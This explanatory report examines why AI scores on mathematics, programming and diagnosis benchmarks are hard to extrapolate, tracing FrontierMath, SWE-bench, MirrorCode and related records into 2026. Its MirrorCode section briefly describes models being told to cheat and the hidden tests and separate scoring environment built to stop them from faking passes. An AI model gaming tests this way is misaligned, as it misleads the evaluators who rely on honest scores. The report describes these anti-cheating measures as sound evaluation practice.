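# Why AI progress on expert benchmarks in mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis is hard to extrapolate

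## What expert benchmarks measure and what extrapolating them assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Expert benchmarks contain work that trained professionals find hard, such as research-level mathematics problems, bugs in large software projects, and medical cases with obscure causes. AI scores on these benchmarks have risen fast in the past few years, though unevenly, and forecasters often extrapolate from past scores to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two. How reliable these estimates are depends first on what goes into a single score.

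### From question to score

A benchmark is an indirect measure of something that nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. A model that scores 90% has answered nine in ten of those problems correctly. Researchers can only infer from the score that the model can reason mathematically, but according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report the score and the ability as if they were the same thing.

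FrontierMath, for example, is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives one problem and a note on the type of answer required. It can write out its reasoning and run Python code. It can use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), but must give an answer once it has used 660,000. The answer must be a short Python function that returns, say, a whole number. A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or no answer scores zero. The hardest tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the 41 private problems changes the score by about 2.4 percentage points.

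A published score reflects both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through a task. The scaffold therefore matters a great deal when comparing scores. FrontierMath's scaffold is simple, but programming tests need a more elaborate one that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* ranks the scaffold as the set-up choice with the largest effect on such tests.

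The other is inference effort, the computing a model may use on a task when it is tested, including long reasoning and repeated attempts. For example, on an earlier version of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* with 48 private problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded, a measure called pass@2, raises the total to eight problems and the score to 17% without any improvement in the model.

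Evaluators also have to decide who may see the questions. Publishing them lets outsiders check the test, but the questions can then easily end up in the text companies train their models on. Keeping them private reduces that risk, though private questions may still be shared with some companies. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20.

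Forecasters usually work with the frontier score, the best score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date. This score can't fall over time, because a weaker new model doesn't change the record. A high score from a lucky run also stays in the record. The frontier score includes only models that someone has tested. For example, Epoch AI has no results for models that companies use only internally on the benchmarks it runs itself.

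### How graders check mathematics, code and diagnoses

Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, sorts them by whether an ordinary program, a language model or people mark the answers. Ordinary programs are by far the cheapest, which largely explains why mathematics and programming dominate. Both have many verifiable tasks, meaning ones whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically. Diagnoses are harder to check this way, but medicine has many published cases with a known final diagnosis, and doctors can attempt the same cases for comparison.

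The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating marking pushes evaluators towards testing what a machine can score, at the expense of what they wanted to know. So the three fields are not a fair sample of expert work, and the tests don't fairly represent each field.

In mathematics, the simplest check compares a final answer with the known one, as FrontierMath does. This takes little effort, but a model can reach the right answer through a bad argument. A formal proof avoids this problem because the model writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a companion set of unsolved problems, limited to those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read each AI-written proof.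 People still have to check ordinary written proofs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two judges mark each solution against detailed guidelines, and Google entered its system's solutions anonymously into the same process.

Programming benchmarks usually check code with a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare its behavior with what was expected. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), evaluators then run two sets of tests that the model isn't shown. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. The second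 passes both before and after, and catches repairs that break something else. The model gets full credit if every test passes, even if the code is clumsy, and no credit if an otherwise good repair fails a single test.

Grading a diagnosis takes more judgement, because two doctors can describe one illness in different words. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions and order tests before giving one diagnosis. A second language model compares this with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale written by physicians. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, on the grounds that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians also graded a sample to check the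 second model's grades.

Other medical tests are scored differently. The Bond score, one of several scales in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), awards its full five points if the doctor's list of candidate diagnoses, called the differential, includes the right one. In *Performance of large language model in cross-specialty medical scenarios*, a panel of clinicians used a ten-point scheme that gave partial credit for sound reasoning. A model that lists the right disease second would get full marks on the Bond score but could fail the case under Nori and colleagues' rule, so two figures for "diagnostic accuracy" may well measure different things.

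### Ceiling, saturation and contamination

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score possible in practice, which is often below 100% because some tasks or answers are faulty. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a change to a code-analysis tool, and its tests load a function named `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the task description. A programmer who makes the change correctly but picks another name fails. If ten of the 500 tasks were like this, the ceiling for anyone working from the descriptions alone would be 98%.

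A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that its scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a ceiling of 95%, and the three leading models score 92%, 93% and 94%. Each model is only one question ahead of the next, so another hundred questions of the same kind could easily reverse their order. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) turns this idea into a statistical measure. The paper distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the best models have similar scores well below the ceiling, such as around 30%. A stagnant test can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

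Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nonetheless included the parameter's name in its written reasoning, along with roughly the software version that introduced it. Such contamination can let a model score higher on a faulty benchmark than it could by relying only on the task descriptions, so a very high score on such a benchmark is a reason to suspect contamination.

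### Three assumptions behind an extrapolation

To extrapolate, a forecaster fits a curve to the frontier scores so far and reads off a later point. This assumes that the score keeps measuring the same thing, that the curve keeps its shape, and that gains on the benchmark carry over to real work. The extent to which they carry over is called transfer. Measurement specialists discuss the first assumption under construct validity (whether a test measures what its makers say it measures) and transfer under external validity (whether results hold outside the test).

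An invented example shows how a benchmark score, a score on new tasks and the share of a company's bugs that a model fixes can diverge. Suppose the best score on a benchmark of software bugs starts at 20% and rises 12 percentage points every six months. For each date, someone also writes new, equally hard tasks that no model can have seen in training. A software company gives the leading model every bug in its queue and records the share it fixes unaided. Up to month 18, that share is always half the score on the new tasks. The last four rows show the forecast for month 24 and three possible outcomes.

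| | Recorded score | Score on fresh tasks | Company's bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Month 6 | 32% | 32% | 16% |
| Month 12 | 44% | 44% | 22% |
| Month 18 | 56% | 56% | 28% |
| Month 24, forecast | 68% | 68% | 34% |
| Month 24, the test leaks | 68% | 56% | 28% |
| Month 24, progress slows | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Month 24, the gain does not transfer | 68% | 68% | 28% |

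If the test's tasks leak into the newest model's training data, the recorded score still lands exactly on the line, and skill on unfamiliar bugs is still worth half its value at the company. But the extra 12 points come from memorized tasks, and the model repairs new bugs no better than its predecessor did. Legitimate changes to the evaluation can also break the first assumption, such as correcting faulty tasks, raising the token budget or improving the scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant scaffold upgrade in February 2026. Scores from before and after such a change belong to separate series, even if a chart joins them with one line.

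When progress slows, the score is still accurate and the company still gets half of it, but the gain is 4 points instead of the 12 the straight line predicted, though it could as easily have been 24. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, has the rough impression that capabilities jump every 18 months or so, and an 18-month record might contain one such jump or none. The straight line can't continue past month 40 anyway, because it reaches 100% there. That is one reason forecasters also use scales without a maximum, such as the time horizon, which rates a model by how long its tasks take a human expert, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

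In the last row, the model has become better at bugs like those in the benchmark, but the company's remaining bugs are different. Perhaps the reports are vague, or the fix depends on something only a colleague knows. People disagree about how often this happens, even inside Epoch AI. Burnham holds that a score supports claims about tasks like those in the test, and that people go wrong by expecting more. Adamczewski answers that it is very hard to say which tasks count as similar. He adds that in 2020 he would have predicted much larger economic effects from models scoring about 50% on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, than the world saw when models reached that score.

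A forecaster who checks only the recorded score would count the forecast as successful in both the leak and the failed transfer, since both rows show 68%. The forecaster would need fresh tasks to find the leak and workplace records to find the failed transfer. Errors can also cancel out. If slower progress brought the score to only 60% and a leak added 8 points, the recorded score would still match the forecast.

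AI companies, governments and buyers all have reasons to want these forecasts. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting coding capabilities as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), relays to policymakers an outlook to 2030 in which progress might slow, level off or continue. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports, and buyers have to guess whether next year's system will make this year's purchase a poor choice. Benchmark builders need forecasts too, because a test that takes six months to write may be too easy by the time it is ready.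 Forecasts from a single benchmark mostly reach from a few months to about two years ahead, largely because the tests don't stay useful for longer. In the Epoch AI discussion, the host put the useful life of most benchmarks at months, and of very good ones at a year or two. Forecasting further ahead means predicting scores on a test that no longer separates the best models, or on one that nobody has written yet.

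## The record in mathematics

Since 2021, one mathematics test after another has become too easy to measure the progress of AI systems. The record therefore consists of short series of scores, each on a different kind of mathematics.

### From school problems to the Olympiad

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that all AI systems struggled with grade-school word problems in 2021. GSM8K, a set of such problems, came out that year, and OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 92% of them in March 2023. MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, also came out in 2021 but stayed difficult for longer. The best model its creators tried solved 6.9%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in mid-2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a sample of 500 problems in September 2024.

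Evaluators then moved to contests for the strongest school students. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, each worth almost seven percentage points, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 exam, and o1, announced four months after GPT-4o, averaged 74%. Most of that gain came from training the model to reason at length before it answers, and nobody could have predicted it from the scores of earlier models.

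The International Mathematical Olympiad requires written proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal result, according to The Sociable. Its developers told Scientific American that it gave no answer to the sixth problem, so it must have earned full marks on the other five. The contest has only six new problems a year, which gives forecasters very little data for estimating a trend.

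### FrontierMath and its two versions

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems far harder than those in any school contest. The current version has 338 problems, all but twelve of them private. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 of the problems, and Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, contains the other 43. Epoch AI says Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks to solve.

When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems. The next data point is uncertain. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an Epoch AI evaluator wrote that o3-mini got 11% in Epoch AI's own run and that the reason for the higher scores was unknown. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a better scaffold,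 more inference effort, and a different selection of problems as possible reasons, since OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. A trend line from 2% to 25% is almost three times as steep as one from 2% to 10%.

Epoch AI also raised its token limit tenfold on 13 November 2025, because more and more models were running out of tokens. GPT-5 Pro had set the Tier 4 record of 13% the month before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19% on Tier 4 and 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 under the new limit. LLM Stats' *FrontierMath Leaderboard* lists GPT-5.2 at 40.3% for the end of 2025, but it lists the much newer GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6%, so it probably mixes runs on different sets of problems. Epoch AI's own runs are safer to use where they exist.

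In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so leaked answers don't explain the record.

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the whole test with version 2 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 98% on Tier 4, which matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems, and described the test as saturated.

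| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Best at launch | under 2% | – | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | 1, larger token budget | Epoch AI |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 40% | – | 1 | LLM Stats |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | 2 | The Decoder |
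| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | 2 | OpenAI |

The January and June rows can't be read as a trend, because some of the 57-point rise on Tier 4 comes from the repairs. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 were among the 48 private problems, and version 1 marked every answer to them as wrong, GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers came from only 29 sound problems, a rate of 52%. The repairs would then account for roughly 21 of the 57 points, and better models for the other 36. Finding the true split would require running the older model on version 2.

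### Tests made of unsolved problems

Epoch AI had begun work on a successor to FrontierMath before models saturated it. In January 2026 it released a pilot of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of research problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. An editorial board of three mathematicians checks that each problem is notable enough, and the lowest of the collection's four tiers is "Moderately Interesting". Because the answers are unknown, each problem needs its own program to check proposed solutions. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check such a table in moments, although finding one is very hard.

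GPT-5.4 Pro solved the first problem in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it, at least some of the time, when run in Epoch AI's own scaffold. In July Epoch AI removed that problem from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. In August it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. A day earlier it had credited humans with solving a problem in group theory, because the solvers could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. By September it had seen enough of these cases to add a "human + AI" label, which it applied to several earlier solutions, according to its log of changes.

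The collection grew to 50 problems in July, and Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of them have no solution of the required form. The percentage of problems solved would therefore mean little, because the total keeps changing and nobody knows how many of the problems have such a solution.

The other successor, FrontierMath Erdős, dates from September 2026 and does have a percentage score. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs them, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open. He chose only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so the benchmark can include general statements as well as searches for a particular object.

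In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a program called Comparator checks each submission. It compiles the proof in an isolated environment and compares the theorem with a trusted copy, in case the model has proved a different statement that looks similar. It then rejects any proof with extra assumptions and runs every step through Lean's core checker again. The model works without internet access and gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

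GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the test's 68 conjectures, for a score of 3%. The four other models tested, including Claude Fable 5, resolved none. In the same run, Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős first posed in 1931, but the solution cost $405, too much to count towards the score. If OpenAI had priced the model about a quarter lower, the same work would have scored 4%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that with larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, for more than $220,000 in total. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single run understates what the model can sometimes do.

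The score may also understate mathematical ability because the model has to write everything in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. That 25% combines everyone's efforts at any cost, so it is not a benchmark score. Published solutions will end up in training data, so a fair comparison of later models has to leave out conjectures solved before their training ended. The remaining conjectures are probably harder, and a better model could well get a lower percentage on them.

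Human referees can judge proofs that are impractical to write in Lean. For the First Proof project, research mathematicians supplied ten questions that they had answered but not yet published. In the first round, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, and two were correct, The Sociable reports. In the second, seven of ten questions received at least one passing grade, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. The rounds used different questions and different systems, so their results can't be used to establish a trend. The second round also took thirty referees to grade 39 submissions, and the organizers would need to repeat that work for every new model.

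### The proofs of October and November 2026

While these benchmarks were still new, AI companies were publishing proofs of much more famous conjectures. The unit-distance result in May was the first historically significant one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August and released papers on 372 open problems on 6 October.

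That release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for a class of optimization problems, finding an approximate solution even slightly better than the standard method's is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast method is likely to exist. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that the proof came with a Lean certificate, but that people had understood almost none of the 372 results. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced proofs of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how strongly waves can concentrate as they travel, and of the related Kakeya conjecture.

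On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. It determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and passes several independent checkers. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still includes 13 intermediate statements from the Lean version without proving them.

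Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that this is not true of the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of steps for the permanent grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) in Anthropic's proof, for some constant c, and exp(c(log n)^(5/4)) in OpenAI's. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, but they are far below the roughly 2^n steps of the best known method.

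Mathematicians had long seen VP ≠ VNP as an easier problem to try before P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. P ≠ NP is still open, and 51 of Bloom's 68 conjectures were still open at the end of October.

It is also hard to tell from a list of successes how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom, building on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, point out that companies announce solved problems without disclosing everything they tried, what it cost or how much people helped. The October release is a partial exception. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. These rates depend heavily on which problems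 the company selects, so a forecaster can't treat them as a time series.

### What a forecaster could have inferred in late 2025

By December 2025, the score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 had risen from under 2% to about 40% in 13 months, or roughly three points a month. A straight line through those two points reaches 58% in June 2026 and 100% in August 2027. The actual score in June was 87%, and although repairs to the test explain some of the difference, the line almost certainly rose too slowly. Still, a forecaster who used it would have been right that the test would probably be useless within two years.

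According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 57% of the problems on the same test had been solved by at least one model by October 2025, and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI judged then that less than 70% were within reach of existing models. His estimate was little guide to how models released eight months later would perform.

No score on FrontierMath corresponds to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Every FrontierMath problem has an answer its author already knows, and a model can sometimes reach that answer without a proof. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, told Epoch AI that the models' solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another author thought models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. Someone who knew in 2025 that a model would soon score 88% on Tier 4 still wouldn't have known whether the model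 could prove anything new.

The scores from 2026 support this. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 in June and 0% on the Erdős conjectures by September, while GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the conjectures. The low scores were also a very poor guide to the rest of the year, since the Riemann proof followed within three months. Part of the reason is the difference in inference effort. The benchmark allows $300 per problem, whereas The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on its September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

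People who trusted the general trend got the direction right. When Epoch AI launched Open Problems in January 2026, it thought AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved, and GPT-5.4 Pro did so within about two months. But Epoch AI expected this partly because AI had already solved several minor Erdős problems, and it gave no date for anything as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

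The most useful evidence that a proof was near came from related results, and only shortly beforehand. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson recounts that someone at a dinner the evening before the Riemann proof asked him whether it was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, because AI had already shown that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line. That result was part of OpenAI's October release, and the number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, remarked that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. Researchers working on Unique Games had at most a few weeks' warning, from rumors, and three of them rushed out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

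Forecasting is difficult mainly because each benchmark stops measuring progress once models solve most of its problems, just when forecasters want to know how models will do on harder ones. Scores on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from under 2% to 87% in 19 months, and models saturated Tier 4 within 14 months of its release. Test builders choose problems that current models fail, so scores on every new test start near zero, and the last score on the old test is almost no help in predicting how fast they will rise. Forecasters can follow the percentage of problems solved on the Erdős benchmark for a while, but a famous conjecture is either proved or not. They can put a probability on a proof of P ≠ NP by 2028, but they can't extrapolate it from earlier scores.

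## The record in programming

Test designers could keep making programming tasks larger. The first widely used test had models write single functions, and one of the newest has them rebuild whole programs over several days. As in mathematics, models scored low on each new test at first.

### From one function to one repair

HumanEval, which OpenAI published in July 2021, has 164 short exercises. The model gets the first line of a Python function and a brief description of what it should do, and writes the rest. A few tests then check the code. OpenAI's Codex solved 29% of the exercises on the first try, and about 70% when allowed 100 tries at each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% on the first try in June 2024.

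Most professional programming means changing code that already exists. In October 2023, a Princeton-led group released SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Anthropic's Claude 2 fixed 2% of the problems. Some reports were too vague to act on, so OpenAI paid programmers to screen the tasks and in August 2024 released a screened set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of those.

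One of the 500 comes from Astropy, a library of astronomy code. It lets users join small mathematical models into larger ones, and its function `separability_matrix` produces a table of which outputs depend on which inputs. A user joined two straight-line models, and the table correctly showed each output depending only on its own input. When the user put that pair inside a larger model, the table wrongly showed both outputs depending on both inputs. The user reported the commands and the resulting table, adding that this looked like a bug but that they might be missing something.

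The model has to find the cause, which is one line in a helper function that joins two tables. The line should copy in the second table, but instead it fills the space with ones, which mean "depends on". Astropy's developers fixed the fault by replacing the `1` with the variable `right`.

The evaluators test the model's edit rather than comparing it with the developers' edit. They add the developers' updated test file and run 15 tests. Two of these use nested models and fail on the old code, while the other 13 cover cases that already worked. If all 15 pass, the task counts as solved, even if the developers would have rejected the edit.

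Most of the 500 repairs are small. The programmers who screened them estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

The record on SWE-bench Verified reached 49% in October 2024 and 73% in May 2025, and then rose more slowly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025 and was still first on 25 March 2026 in AgentWiki's *Benchmark Leaderboard* (2026), a compilation of published scores. The next three models were within 1.3 points of it. By June, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5%, according to R&D World (2026), which collected the figures from the companies' documents. In March, after four flat months, a forecaster could reasonably have decided that the test had reached its ceiling. It is uncertain how much of the rise to 95.5% reflects better programming, because some of the tasks are faulty or contaminated.

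### Larger jobs and new versions

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the developers' solutions average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5 led at launch with 23%. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that it scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified. By June 2026 Mythos 5 had scored 80.3% on Pro, and the gap between the two tests had shrunk from 52 points to 15. Scale AI ran the first models in one scaffold and Anthropic ran Mythos 5 in another, which may explain some of the rise.

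Terminal-Bench covers work that programmers do by typing commands, such as compiling a large program or setting up a server. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute released it in May 2025, and its versions differ so much that a score means little without the version number. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 in R&D World's table, and 44.5% on version 4.0 in the table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September. Differences in set-up could account for some of that 40-point drop, but most of it probably comes from harder tasks. Version 3.0 came between these two, and Claude Opus 5 led on it with 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A chart of the best Terminal-Bench scores in 2026 that left out the version numbers would make AI appear to get much worse at programming over the summer.

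FrontierCode has a similar problem. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had open-source maintainers write grading criteria for each task. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on it in June. In OpenAI's September table, the same model scored 53.5% on the main part of version 1.1. The difference must come from the version, the choice of tasks or the set-up.

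| Test | Typical job | Early record | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | One function | 29%, July 2021 | 92%, June 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | One repair, usually under an hour's work | 33%, Aug 2024 | 95.5%, June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | One change across about four files | 23%, Sept 2025 | 80.3%, June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, then 2.1 | One job at the command line | about 50%, Nov 2025 | 88.0%, June 2026 |
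| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harder jobs at the command line | – | 57.9%, Sept 2026 |

Models took almost three years to go from 29% to 92% on HumanEval, but nine months to go from 23% to 80% on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are far larger. A forecast based on the pace of progress on HumanEval would have greatly underestimated how quickly scores rose on SWE-bench Pro.

### MirrorCode

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI wanted a programming test that he could make harder without inventing a new kind of task, so Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the program's documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the original that it can run. If the documentation doesn't explain how the program prints a date, the model can run the program on a date and look at the output.

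The 25 programs include file utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages. Each has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of them. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model so that it can't write a program that merely looks up the expected outputs. Epoch AI also moves the finished code to a separate environment before scoring, so that the model can't pass off the original program as its own. When Epoch AI told models to cheat, none succeeded.

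Because a program must pass every test to count as solved, a nearly perfect one can count as unsolved. This happened with gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, a job that might take an unaided engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI calls near-perfect, and failed one on a rarely used command for editing date annotations.

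The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with a score of 56% at the launch in June 2026, and that every model failed the most complex programs. The easier programs had stopped being a challenge well before that. Rein (2026) had announced in *MirrorCode* on 10 April that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Adamczewski had planned a very hard test to allow for progress, but he said in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion from May, that models had since saturated many of the tasks from the early phase of the project.

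He could at least raise it by choosing larger programs. The simplest candidates are utilities such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. Pkl, a programming language from Apple with roughly 100,000 lines of code, is among the largest in the benchmark. The same set-up would in principle work for programs with tens of millions of lines. Adamczewski's best guess in May was that the leading models could rebuild anything up to about 100,000 lines if they had more tokens, but he was very unsure. He found it hard to believe that AI could rebuild the largest software projects in history, which took hundreds of people many years, but equally hard to rule out given what the models had already done.

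Results depend heavily on how much time and money a model is allowed. One MirrorCode run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many programming benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task. ProgramBench, a similar test that Meta released in May 2026, has 200 programs and allows six hours for each, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. Opus 4.7 needed more than twice that long for gotree. MirrorCode's current leaderboard limits each attempt to seven days, so it would cut off a repeat of the 19-day run.

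That leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, with three attempts and up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. For its MirrorCode paper, Epoch AI tested models on all 25 programs, used up to six languages and allowed 1 billion tokens for most attempts. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores. A forecaster therefore can't find a trend by comparing a score from the paper with a newer one from the leaderboard.

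Contamination is another concern, because the programs are open source and models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorized code. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some that they apparently had memorized, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the results. The estimates of how long people would take are much weaker evidence. Adamczewski said in May that they were guesses not based on any data, and the upper estimate for gotree is more than eight times the lower one. Lines of code are a cruder measure of difficulty, but anyone can count them.

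### Mathematics and software on one scale

Percentages on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro have no common unit, so they can't show whether a model is better at mathematics or at programming. Epoch AI addresses this with two specialized versions of its Capabilities Index, one built from mathematics benchmarks and one from software benchmarks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its software score of 164 was below Fable 5.1's 167.

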